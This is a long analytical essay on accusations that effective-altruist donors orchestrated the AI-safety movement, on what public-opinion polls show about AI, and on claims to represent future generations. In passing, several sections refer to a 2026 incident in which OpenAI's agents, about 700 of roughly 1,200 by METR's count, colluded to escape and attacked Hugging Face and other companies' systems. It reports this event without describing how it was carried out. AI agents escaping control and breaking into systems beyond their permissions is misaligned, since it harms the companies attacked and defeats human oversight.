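Horizon's shared funding is not in dispute. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

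An August 2022 Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship is in some tension with these answers. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. That looks like a preference for people interested in the subject, which is much weaker than a loyalty test, but it would still have skewed who applied.

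Little of this was secret, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy stated on a web page that they would help draft legislation. But few constituents of the senators involved would have known to look. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of an intermediary suggested an attempt to mask the connection. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly separate foundation.

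The same article contains a better example of concealment. Jeff Alstott is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. He wrote a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. In one email, he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the draft wasn't final and that Open Philanthropy's money didn't influence its recommendations. People often circulate unfinished drafts privately, and nothing in the email shows that a donor asked for this one. Still, dozens of congressional staff may have read a proposal that voters had no chance to hear about.

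### The Stanford Review's chain of events

The Stanford Review begins with how quickly Congress acted. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about its agents, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to allow AI systems to be shut down, and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The timing is less suspicious than it sounds, because a draft of the FRONTIER Act was already public in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Lieu had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023, and he openly cited the attack as a reason for his bill. The Review also raises campaign donations from Anthropic. Those are worth checking in public filings, but a company's disclosed donations to lawmakers who regulate it are ordinary lobbying and would not show that anyone staged a crisis.

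The Review misdescribes the letter "Pacing the Frontier" as a call to slow AI down, when the signatories asked for the means to do so if necessary. The Review is more accurate about who organized the letter, because it quotes the letter's acknowledgment of "organizational support from two independent nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI." The coordination was open, since the organizers named themselves and so did more than three-quarters of the signatories on the launch-day list.

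As evidence of a hidden network, the Review lists the organizers' past jobs, forum accounts, donations and donors. Even if every item is correct, the list shows only shared beliefs and some shared money. A personal donation to a political committee that Anthropic also supports, for instance, would show only that the donor and Anthropic liked the same candidates. At least one item is wrong. The Review states that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but Anthony Aguirre directs the institute, and Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, names the physicist Max Tegmark as a co-founder. An error about who runs a leading organization is a reason to check the other items before repeating them.

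METR and Redwood published their investigation of the attack on August 26. The Review treats their staff's ties to EA as evidence that the report was part of the plan. Some institutional ties, such as Coefficient's funding of Redwood, are real and could have influenced how the investigators interpreted their findings. Those ties can't explain the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed it first, and OpenAI described it in its own technical report even though it had strong reason to play it down. The Review also says all of the roughly 1,200 agents colluded to escape, but METR counted about 700 that joined the attack.

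The Review bases its suspicion about Coxon on timing, saying that a newspaper interview and several early reposts came too close to his first post. If its timings are right, Coxon had prepared his announcement with a reporter, and some people probably knew it was coming. Employees who resign in protest often do this because it is the best way to be noticed. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican recalls that right-wing influencers asked almost at once whether the whole thing was a campaign, then traced the funding to nonprofits such as METR. To show hidden control, the Review would need evidence that someone else wrote Coxon's statement, paid him to leave or chose the date, and it offers none.

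The chain ends with Amodei's essay of September 12, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon supported. Musk's support fits poorly with the idea of an effective altruist plot, since in March he had shared Sacks's attack on one of the safety organizations and called the allegations "troubling." Rival executives might have many reasons to endorse a slowdown, including real alarm after their own agents broke into other companies' systems, or hope for rules that would burden smaller competitors.

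The Review shows that people who already agreed with one another, some of them with common funders, openly organized a letter and took advantage of the news. It concedes that the recommendations might well reduce existential risk, then asks about the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they are. Its larger claim depends on the order of events. Messages showing that the organizers of the letter, the investigators and Coxon planned these steps together would be stronger evidence, but nobody has produced any so far.

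### Humans First

The charge has much more substance for Humans First, because another safety organization set it up. Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, says he began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague there incorporated what became Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. An organizer said the center had "incubated" the group and lent it money to be repaid from donations, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

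The center's staff also looked for people to lead it. They asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who heads another safety group, to suggest someone to run the conservative side. He suggested Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump who had helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Alex McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led the left-wing side.

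In March 2026 Humans First held at least nine town halls, starting in Florida. Spitfire News attended one in a Manhattan church, where more than fifty people, most of them apparently liberal, talked about jobs, surveillance and chatbots that flatter their users. The organizers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group called itself a grassroots organization. When Spitfire's reporter asked who paid for it, an organizer told her about the Center for AI Safety.

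Half an hour into that meeting, Sacks shared an essay on X by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play." The post drew more than 21 million views. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel says that the founders didn't advertise their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, that the group's website left them out, and that its early Instagram account showed almost only staff of EA-aligned organizations. In his view, the effective altruists needed a group that conservatives wouldn't recognize as theirs. He also says the group's real purpose is to control what AI systems may say, but he offers little support for this beyond his distrust of the word "safety."

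Allen replied that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged." The Center for AI Safety denied that effective altruists had used it to plant the group, and wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better."

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. She said left and right speak to their supporters too differently to share a group. In Transformer's view, the astroturf charge also played a significant part. The left wing began to form its own organization, and McCoy has since left. Allen left too, because he wanted a group outside both parties. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. In it, they objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on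 the public, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

Kremer answered the astroturf charge in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She said that Dustin Moskovitz had not donated to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him." The last statement may be literally true, but Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and the center then lent money to Humans First, so part of the loan may have come from Moskovitz indirectly. The Examiner's statement that the early funding "came from Open Philanthropy" seems to leave out the center's loan. Humans First was legally its own corporation from January, but by Steinhauser's account the center's staff were still helping to find its leaders.

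By late summer Humans First had not repaid the loan. Kremer told Transformer she planned to raise the money over the following months, but wouldn't say how much the group owed. The group also didn't say whether it had other funders.

Schachtel is right about the origin. A research nonprofit founded Humans First, paid its first bills and recruited people to speak to conservatives, so it did not begin as a grassroots movement. The organizers only partly concealed the sponsor, since they named it when reporters asked. No one has proven that the center still has any control. As a creditor it could have influence, depending on the terms of the debt, which nobody outside the two organizations has seen. Kremer has hired her own advisers, many of them Trump campaign veterans, and it seems unlikely that effective altruists write her speeches.

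The people at the protests are real too. In July, more than 30 residents marched in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a planned data center they had been fighting at council meetings. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a photograph Humans First had posted were AI-generated. But most of the marchers knew little about Humans First except its name, and they came to oppose the data center, so the group can't count them as supporters of federal approval of AI models.

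### The accusers' interests and the replies

Several of the accusers have money or power at stake. Sacks has a venture capital firm, and he endorsed Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that claimed to have $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. The group doesn't have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* Transformer later identified Schachtel as a policy adviser to the same group. Sankar's company sells AI software to the government, and Humans First lists it among the companies whose money politicians should refuse. The investor Marc Andreessen, who called one report about Humans First's fundraising "concerning," donates to the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future. When that network launched, Fortune (2025) noted that its position would mostly match Sacks's.

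None of this refutes the charge. Schachtel is a venture capitalist, but he was right about who founded Humans First. Critics without an obvious stake in AI companies, including the academics in Politico's report, have also objected to the movement's influence. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attacks effective altruism from the left as a philosophy that lets the very rich excuse their power. If someone on either side has a stake in the dispute, that is a reason to ask for documents that support their claims.

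The accusers also look coordinated by the Stanford Review's standard. Schachtel wrote an essay, Sacks promoted it during the group's meeting, Musk repeated it by morning, and Schachtel turned up at an organization Sacks had endorsed. Most likely, people who agree shared an article they liked. There was a clearer case of hidden authorship on September 27, when someone circulated a hostile brief about Amodei, intended for Trump, just before Amodei and Trump had dinner. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, could not establish where the brief came from.

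Effective altruists usually reply that nobody is in charge. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Zachary Robinson, whose Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. A movement without a leader can still contain groups that coordinate, so this reply only rebuts the charge against the movement as a whole. Disagreements among the industry's opponents are better evidence against coordination. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes campaigners who regard talk of extinction as industry hype, and safety advocates who think worries about data centers' water use are greatly exaggerated.

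### What the large totals count

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, or close to $1 billion a year. The Washington Examiner presented this as money for shaping the debate about AI, but the figure as described also covers left-of-center political causes, nonprofit grantmaking, lobbying and "dark money" operations. Philanthropists gave less than $600 million to AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's list, and much less in earlier years, so most of the total must have gone to other things. Robinson says global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI has.

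Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion is more relevant because it covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Sacks called it "propaganda money," but the total includes technical research, so it doesn't measure spending on persuasion.

### What other campaigns do

Most of the conduct in these accusations is ordinary. Industry, environmental and civil-rights groups all organize joint letters, start new groups, fund think tanks, look for allies in the other party and brief reporters before an announcement. Preparation by activists didn't make Black bus passengers' anger artificial in 1955. Rosa Parks was an experienced activist when she refused to give up her seat, and local organizers who had already been considering a boycott printed leaflets overnight.

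Paying for congressional fellows is also common. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to do it, and both Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed to the programs run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. His rule is reasonable, but it would have to apply equally to a fellow paid by an environmental foundation who helps write an emissions bill. Offices that don't want to go that far could at least disclose who pays each person working on a bill.

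Safety groups have also begun recruiting online video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on explaining how AI might wipe out humanity. Companies and charities recruit influencers in the same way. The practice becomes deceptive if a group pays for a video and the audience isn't told.

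It is wrong for anyone to invent supporters, route money to hide its source, lie about a sponsor or secretly take a sponsor's orders, because these practices deceive the people who have to judge a campaign. In 2009, for example, a lobbying firm working for a coal industry group sent members of Congress forged letters in the names of local civil-rights and community organizations. The published evidence doesn't show the safety organizations doing any of these things. Humans First has come closest to doing so, by calling itself grassroots while relying on a nonprofit's loan to keep operating. It could settle much of the argument by publishing the loan agreement.

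## Comparing their positions with public opinion

An organization with unusual staff, one main donor and an unelected founder can still ask for something most people want. This is the safety organizations' best reply to the charge that they are an elite. A legislator who rejects a popular proposal because rich people paid for the campaign also overrules the voters who agree with it. The reply is fairly easy to check because an independent pollster can ask the public directly.

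An organization can agree with the majority by coincidence, so agreement alone doesn't give it the right to speak for the public. Nor does agreement show that the organization is right, because a majority can be wrong about how dangerous a technology is. An organization that claims to represent the public should also be willing to change its position when public opinion changes. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause was "broadly popular with the US public" and that the group's job was to channel that popularity into action. He also said the group welcomed people with various worries about AI, provided they agreed with its proposed solutions. That suggests PauseAI would change its tactics before its demand if a poll showed little public support for a pause.

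Polls also measure different things. The same person can agree with a statement when a pollster reads it out, rank the issue below twenty others, and oppose the policy after hearing its trade-offs. Pollsters need separate questions to measure agreement, priority, and support for a policy once its trade-offs are stated, and most of the impressive figures about AI measure only agreement.

### What people say when asked

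Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In the latest round, conducted June 22–28, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The best recent evidence on the speed of development is a poll by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The two organizations paid for the poll, which interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast," 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten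 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

AP-NORC's interviews came soon after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but polls before both events had also found majorities who thought AI was moving too quickly. In a Fox News poll early in 2026, six in ten registered voters said this about the use of AI (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). In a poll for The Economist on May 29–June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents agreed. Only 1 percent of the whole sample thought AI was advancing too slowly.

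Most voters also want regulation, at least in general. According to the *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) from Stagwell, a marketing company whose chairman co-directs the poll, 74 percent favored a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But 63 percent of voters in the Fox News poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. People can want a regulator and doubt that it would work, so an organization that quotes the 74 percent should also mention the 63 percent.

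An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 complicates the charge of elitism. Micah Roberts, a Republican pollster, said the results showed "how negativity toward AI drops as people become higher-educated," according to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted NBC's report. Safety researchers are much better educated than most Americans, but their wariness of AI is closer to that of people who never went to college than to that of other graduates. Their reasons may differ, though, since Roberts thought the voters' concern was largely about jobs.

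### Polls that the organizations pay for

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a cautious approach to AI, has produced many of the figures that campaigners cite. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported that 72 percent of the 1,001 voters YouGov polled for the institute in July 2023 preferred to slow AI development, while 8 percent preferred to speed it up. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw in the results "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion," by which he meant that ordinary people were more cautious than elites.

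Those figures are close to what independent pollsters have found since. The institute's more elaborate questions need closer reading. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 people to choose between two approaches to AI, and 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach." According to the wording in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, the institute told respondents that the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The alternative was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, and the question mentioned no other benefit of speed. A pollster working for the industry could probably reverse the result by telling respondents that the fast option would bring cancer treatments and the careful one would lead to Chinese dominance.

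The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Ohio and Georgia, in February 2026. It gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, but the respondents came from web panels, which people generally join by choice. A margin of error means more when the pollster recruits at random, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did for its survey of 1,320 adults that summer.

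The Future of Life Institute hired the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, shortly before the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first covers the benefits and risks of advanced AI, then when it might arrive, and later people's overall position. If the questions came in the same order, respondents had already thought about the dangers when they gave their overall view.

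A sponsor's interest doesn't always raise the level of concern a poll finds. After losing his primary for Congress, Alex Bores launched an organization in September 2026 with a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in any of the independent polls above. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Few people would choose the billionaires over the public, and the answer doesn't show whether voters would leave the decision to Congress, a regulator or a safety organization.

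### How high people rank it

AI ranked last among the 13 issues that Bores's pollsters showed voters. How low it ranks in other polls depends a good deal on how many issues people can choose.

*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts which one issue Congress should put first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument that let 3,008 registered voters name two issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll and exit polls that asked about AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that run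 AI models.

| What voters had to say about the issue | Poll, all 2026 | Share saying it |
|---|---|---|
| It should be Congress's top priority | Navigator Research, May | 1% |
| It is the most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October, in Reason | 3% (AI data centers) |
| It is one of their top two issues | The Argument, May–June | 6% |
| It is very important to their vote | Pew Research Center, October | 44% |
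| It was a crucial or major factor in their vote | Exit polls, November, in Reason | More than half (AI data centers) |

An advocate who quotes the bottom row and an opponent who quotes the top one could both be telling the truth. At 44 percent, AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew's survey, far behind the economy at 84 percent but only two points behind abortion. A legislator can learn more from the forced choices about what voters would give up, and more from the separate ratings about how many people care at all.

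### A threat to survival, in 22nd place

Commentators in autumn 2026 often quoted figures from David Shor, a Democratic pollster who runs Blue Rose Research. In the social media post where he gave them, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Shor reported that 64 percent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival." When someone asked how AI ranked among voters' concerns, Shor said it was 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The post doesn't include the sample size, interview dates or full question wording, so an official who wants to use the 64 percent figure would need to ask the firm for them.

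Part of the gap between the two numbers comes from the word "could." Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster can honestly say that AI could threaten humanity. The Argument's poll used a much stronger description, and only 27 percent of its respondents thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. That poll took place months earlier, before the summer's incidents, so timing may also explain some of the difference. But in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, three-quarters of each party's voters already thought that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Many more people seem to accept that AI might be a threat than expect it to kill everyone.

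A rank of 22nd doesn't mean voters are indifferent to AI. Other polling by Shor's firm found that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) describes voters as seeing AI and the cost of living as a single threat, so some people who rank prices first may partly have AI in mind.

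Some of the gap is real, however. In The Argument's poll, 25 percent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2 percent who thought extinction was likely and did rank AI that high. Since 6 percent of all voters put AI in their top two, probably about two-thirds of the voters who care most about AI did not think extinction was likely, although rounding makes that fraction rough.

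It is hard to know why someone would expect extinction and rank it below the price of groceries. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Some may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that AI was going to evolve and that he had no way to control it. Others may never have thought about the question before a pollster asked them. If most of these people feel powerless, an organization could reasonably say that it is taking up a concern they have given up on, but if most don't mean what they told the pollster, the 27 percent figure is itself too high.

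Existential risk also ranks low when people compare it with AI's other dangers. Transformer reported that it came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 survey by Seismic, a group that works to raise public awareness of AI's risks. Seismic had no obvious reason to want that result, which makes the result more credible. A person can sensibly worry more about losing a job than about extinction, because losing the job seems more likely, and still want the government to prevent both. AP-NORC's respondents, who did not have to choose, rated human control of AI about as important as protecting workers. But an organization that works only on extinction can't count every respondent who worries about AI as a supporter.

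### How the question shapes the answer

Many people who answer these polls know little about the subject. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults in March how much they knew about AI, 34 percent said "just some" and 19 percent said "hardly anything." An opinion formed during the interview depends heavily on what the interviewer has just said and may change when the person hears an opposing argument.

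People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were, and about 60 percent agreed. In a second group, nearly as many agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Some of the support for a statement such as "AI could threaten humanity" probably comes from the same tendency. Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking people to choose between two opposing statements, or by giving each half of the sample a different version and publishing both results.

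Polls about competition with China give very different results. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, two-thirds of voters put safe use of AI ahead of competing with China. That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important. Many people probably want AI development to slow down and also want their own country to stay ahead, and each question lets them express only one of these wishes. A safety organization and an industry lobbyist could therefore both claim the support of the same voters for opposing policies.

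### Whether the organizations made the opinion they cite

Pew's figures over time don't fit well with David Sacks's claim that effective altruist money caused Americans' distrust of AI. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. By August 2023 it was 52 percent, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since, even though Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety grew several times over in those later years. But the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement both appeared in the first half of 2023, so they may have contributed to the initial increase, along with tens of millions of people trying a chatbot for themselves.

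People's worries also give little reason to think that safety organizations manufactured public opinion. People mention jobs far more often than extinction, and Reason describes electricity prices as voters' main objection to data centers. If the organizations had shaped these worries, their chief concern, extinction, would be unlikely to rank at the bottom.

Organizations focused on catastrophic AI risk have a stronger influence on the specific belief that AI might kill everyone, since most people can't learn that from using a chatbot. But other things influence this belief too. Theusch attributed the fear to *The Terminator*.

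News can also change opinion quickly. Shor wrote that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, and Mowshowitz attributes that week's rise to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

The organizations can reply that all advocacy tries to persuade people. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, compares his cause with the campaign against the British slave trade, whose leaders changed the public's mind within a couple of decades. Nobody thinks the opposition to slavery was less genuine because campaigners had encouraged it. This is a good reason not to ignore the polls altogether, but an organization that has spent years telling people about a danger can't present their fear as independent confirmation that it was right. It also matters whether the persuasion took place in public, where opponents could respond, or in a survey question that gave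 only one side's reasons.

Some advocates now hope to turn weak agreement into political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that most people favor strong AI regulation but give the issue low priority, and considers how to mobilize them by describing more concrete harms. This may well work, but it wouldn't show that the new supporters shared the original concern about catastrophic risk.

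### What a mandate would need

A few pollsters have asked people about trade-offs. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent said companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent preferred speed despite mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). But "slower progress" is vague, and its burden seems to fall mostly on the companies. Respondents did not have to weigh personal losses such as a delayed medical treatment or a smaller pension fund.

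CBS News and YouGov asked something closer to a policy question when they interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18, 2026. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries. Mowshowitz quotes a widely shared announcement that nearly eight in ten Americans favored "slowing or stopping" AI, but combining the two answers can obscure how few people chose to stop.

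Neither PauseAI nor the Future of Life Institute wants to end all AI, so the CBS result doesn't refute their positions. Someone who told CBS "slow down" might support PauseAI's halt to training, the institute's prohibition on superintelligence, or neither. To find out, a pollster would have to describe each measure, say who would enforce it and what would happen if China refused, and give the best argument against it.

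Elections help only a little more. Before Bores's primary, Brad Carson of Public First, which had spent millions supporting Bores, argued that even a very narrow defeat would prove there was support for AI regulation. In NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, he also warned against reading too much into the result, because voters had other issues on their minds. Bores did lose narrowly, but Carson's warning was sounder than his argument, because nobody can tell how many of Bores's votes were about AI.

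Voters did decide some specific AI questions in November 2026. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centers, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning limits, and opponents of data centers won all but two. These voters were deciding on a definite text and will live with the consequences. They may also have accepted a financial cost, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that more people expected data centers to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. The results are a full mandate, but only for limiting data centers in those places. A safety organization could not fairly claim them as support for a treaty on superintelligence, because people were voting about their electricity bills.

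Based on national polls, an organization that asks for slower AI development and outside oversight can truthfully tell a legislator that most Americans, in both parties, lean the same way. The legislator shouldn't dismiss that concern as one held only by a few donors. None of these polls shows that the public has approved a halt to training, a prohibition on superintelligence or the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, so an organization that wants one of those measures still has to argue for it on its merits.

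## Testing the claim to speak for future people

A pollster can show that a safety organization has misread what living people want, but nobody can poll people who will be born in 2150. They also can't authorize an organization to speak for them, object to what it says or dismiss it.

In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy adds that we know little about what future people will want, and that they will probably want different things from one another. He also reports the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that representatives may use future people to further their own agenda, since future people can't contradict them. A group that wants to ban superintelligence and a company that wants no regulation can both say they are saving future people, the group from extinction and the company from cancer.

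There is still a good reason for someone to speak up for future people. In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010), a political philosopher at Harvard, argues that democracies suffer from "presentism," a bias in their laws toward people now alive. Voters prefer benefits that come soon, politicians want results before they leave office, and the people who will live with the consequences have no vote. But Thompson also sees some good in this bias, because it makes democracies less likely to listen to utopians and revolutionaries who want to sacrifice a living generation for a distant future.

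### Giving future people a proxy

Theorists who think future people can have representatives need something to replace authorization, and González-Ricoy describes several suggestions. Some think it is enough for the relevant audience, such as a court or an international organization, to recognize someone as the representative. Others rely on shared interests, which might let young people represent the unborn. Another suggestion is that a representative might be so independent and well informed that she acts as future people would in her place.

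Safety organizations would probably prefer the last suggestion, because it relies on expertise. But nobody can check whether an organization is acting as people in 2150 would, and those people may know that the danger was much smaller or greater than anyone now thinks. The field's staff are young, which helps a little with shared interests, although a 25-year-old has more in common with someone born in 2040 than with someone born in 2400.

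Ekeli's *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* examines a detailed proposal for a proxy by the political theorist Andrew Dobson. Dobson would reserve some seats in the legislature for representatives of future generations. Only environmentalists could stand or vote in elections for these seats. He assumes that environmentalists care about posterity and understand the threats to it, so they would vote out a representative who neglected it.

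This plan would give environmentalists two votes and everyone else one. Dobson suggests they could give up their ordinary vote, and Ekeli agrees that this might solve that problem. Ekeli's more serious objection is that the plan settles in advance who understands posterity's interests, when citizens reasonably disagree about that. Other people also care about future generations, and pensions and public debt affect those generations too.

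If a legislature gave safety organizations a seat to represent future people, it would be adopting Dobson's plan but giving the role to a different lobby. A medical researcher who wants faster AI development would have no seat, even though she may care just as much about future people.

Ekeli would instead give new powers to legislators elected by everyone in the usual way. Any third of them could delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it, if they made a plausible case that it would seriously harm future people. A court would settle disputes about whether they had made that case. A safety organization could supply the evidence, but voters could still remove the legislators who acted on it.

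### Considering them without a representative

Other theorists doubt that future people need representatives at all. *Future generations in democracy* (2015) argues that what matters is impartial deliberation that takes everyone's interests into account. It also argues that special representatives violate political equality, may distort debate and can undermine the autonomy of the people now making decisions, and that their supporters overlook these drawbacks.

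Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, is more open to proxies but thinks they can't provide full democratic legitimacy. A proxy might be able to include future people in decisions about particular laws. But full legitimacy also requires that people can create and amend the constitution they live under, and unborn people can't do that. Beckman concludes that we should judge long-term policies by whether they are just.

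In a later article, *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) argues that a representative claim can sometimes be legitimate even if nobody has authorized it. An official who accepts both arguments could listen to a safety organization that speaks for future people, but couldn't treat the organization's agreement as those people's consent.

The main weakness of relying on consideration alone is that living people have to do the considering, and the presentism Thompson describes gives them reasons not to. A budget committee can promise to consider the people of 2150 and then spend the money before the next election. It can easily break that promise unless someone has the job of objecting.

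### Protecting their power to decide

Thompson's own proposal requires much less guessing about what future people will want. He thinks the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens can make their own decisions. At a minimum, each generation should leave its successors as much ability to make collective decisions as it had. Under a more demanding version, each generation would increase its successors' control as far as possible without reducing its own.

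Thompson's trustees, unlike ordinary ones, would protect only future people's ability to govern themselves. He imagines the trustees as either a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. They could temporarily stop a law that seriously damaged that ability, subject to court review, and could make governments publish a justification for any damage the governments did to it. Thompson would keep the trustees out of the legislature because they can't have constituents in any normal sense. He thinks international nongovernmental organizations could be useful allies, since they are less tied to the citizens of one country, but he doesn't suggest making them the trustees.

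Thompson's principle gives a strong reason to prevent extinction, because nobody could decide anything afterward, and a similar reason to stop a small group from using AI to take permanent control of a country. The principle also limits what an organization can demand in response to these risks. A ban on superintelligence that no later majority could lift would take a decision away from the people it was meant to protect. The prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants includes conditions for ending it, so it would do better as long as later citizens could judge whether those conditions had been met.

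The main objection is that trusteeship doesn't help much in deciding how much the living should sacrifice. Two trustees equally devoted to future democracy could disagree about how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. Legislators usually have to answer that kind of question.

### What the organizations need to claim

An organization that mentions future generations may mean only that people who will be born have an interest in a livable world, or it may be making the more ambitious claim that the future should contain as many good lives as possible.

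The thin claim needs few premises. A girl born in 2040 will have rights once she exists, and as González-Ricoy points out, people can do things now that will violate them. But policies also affect who is born. If a country bans advanced AI, some people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. A person born in 2150 as a result couldn't easily say that the ban had made her worse off, because without it she wouldn't exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. González-Ricoy thinks most of them believe it can be solved, for example by assigning rights to whoever is alive in 2150, regardless of who they turn out to be.

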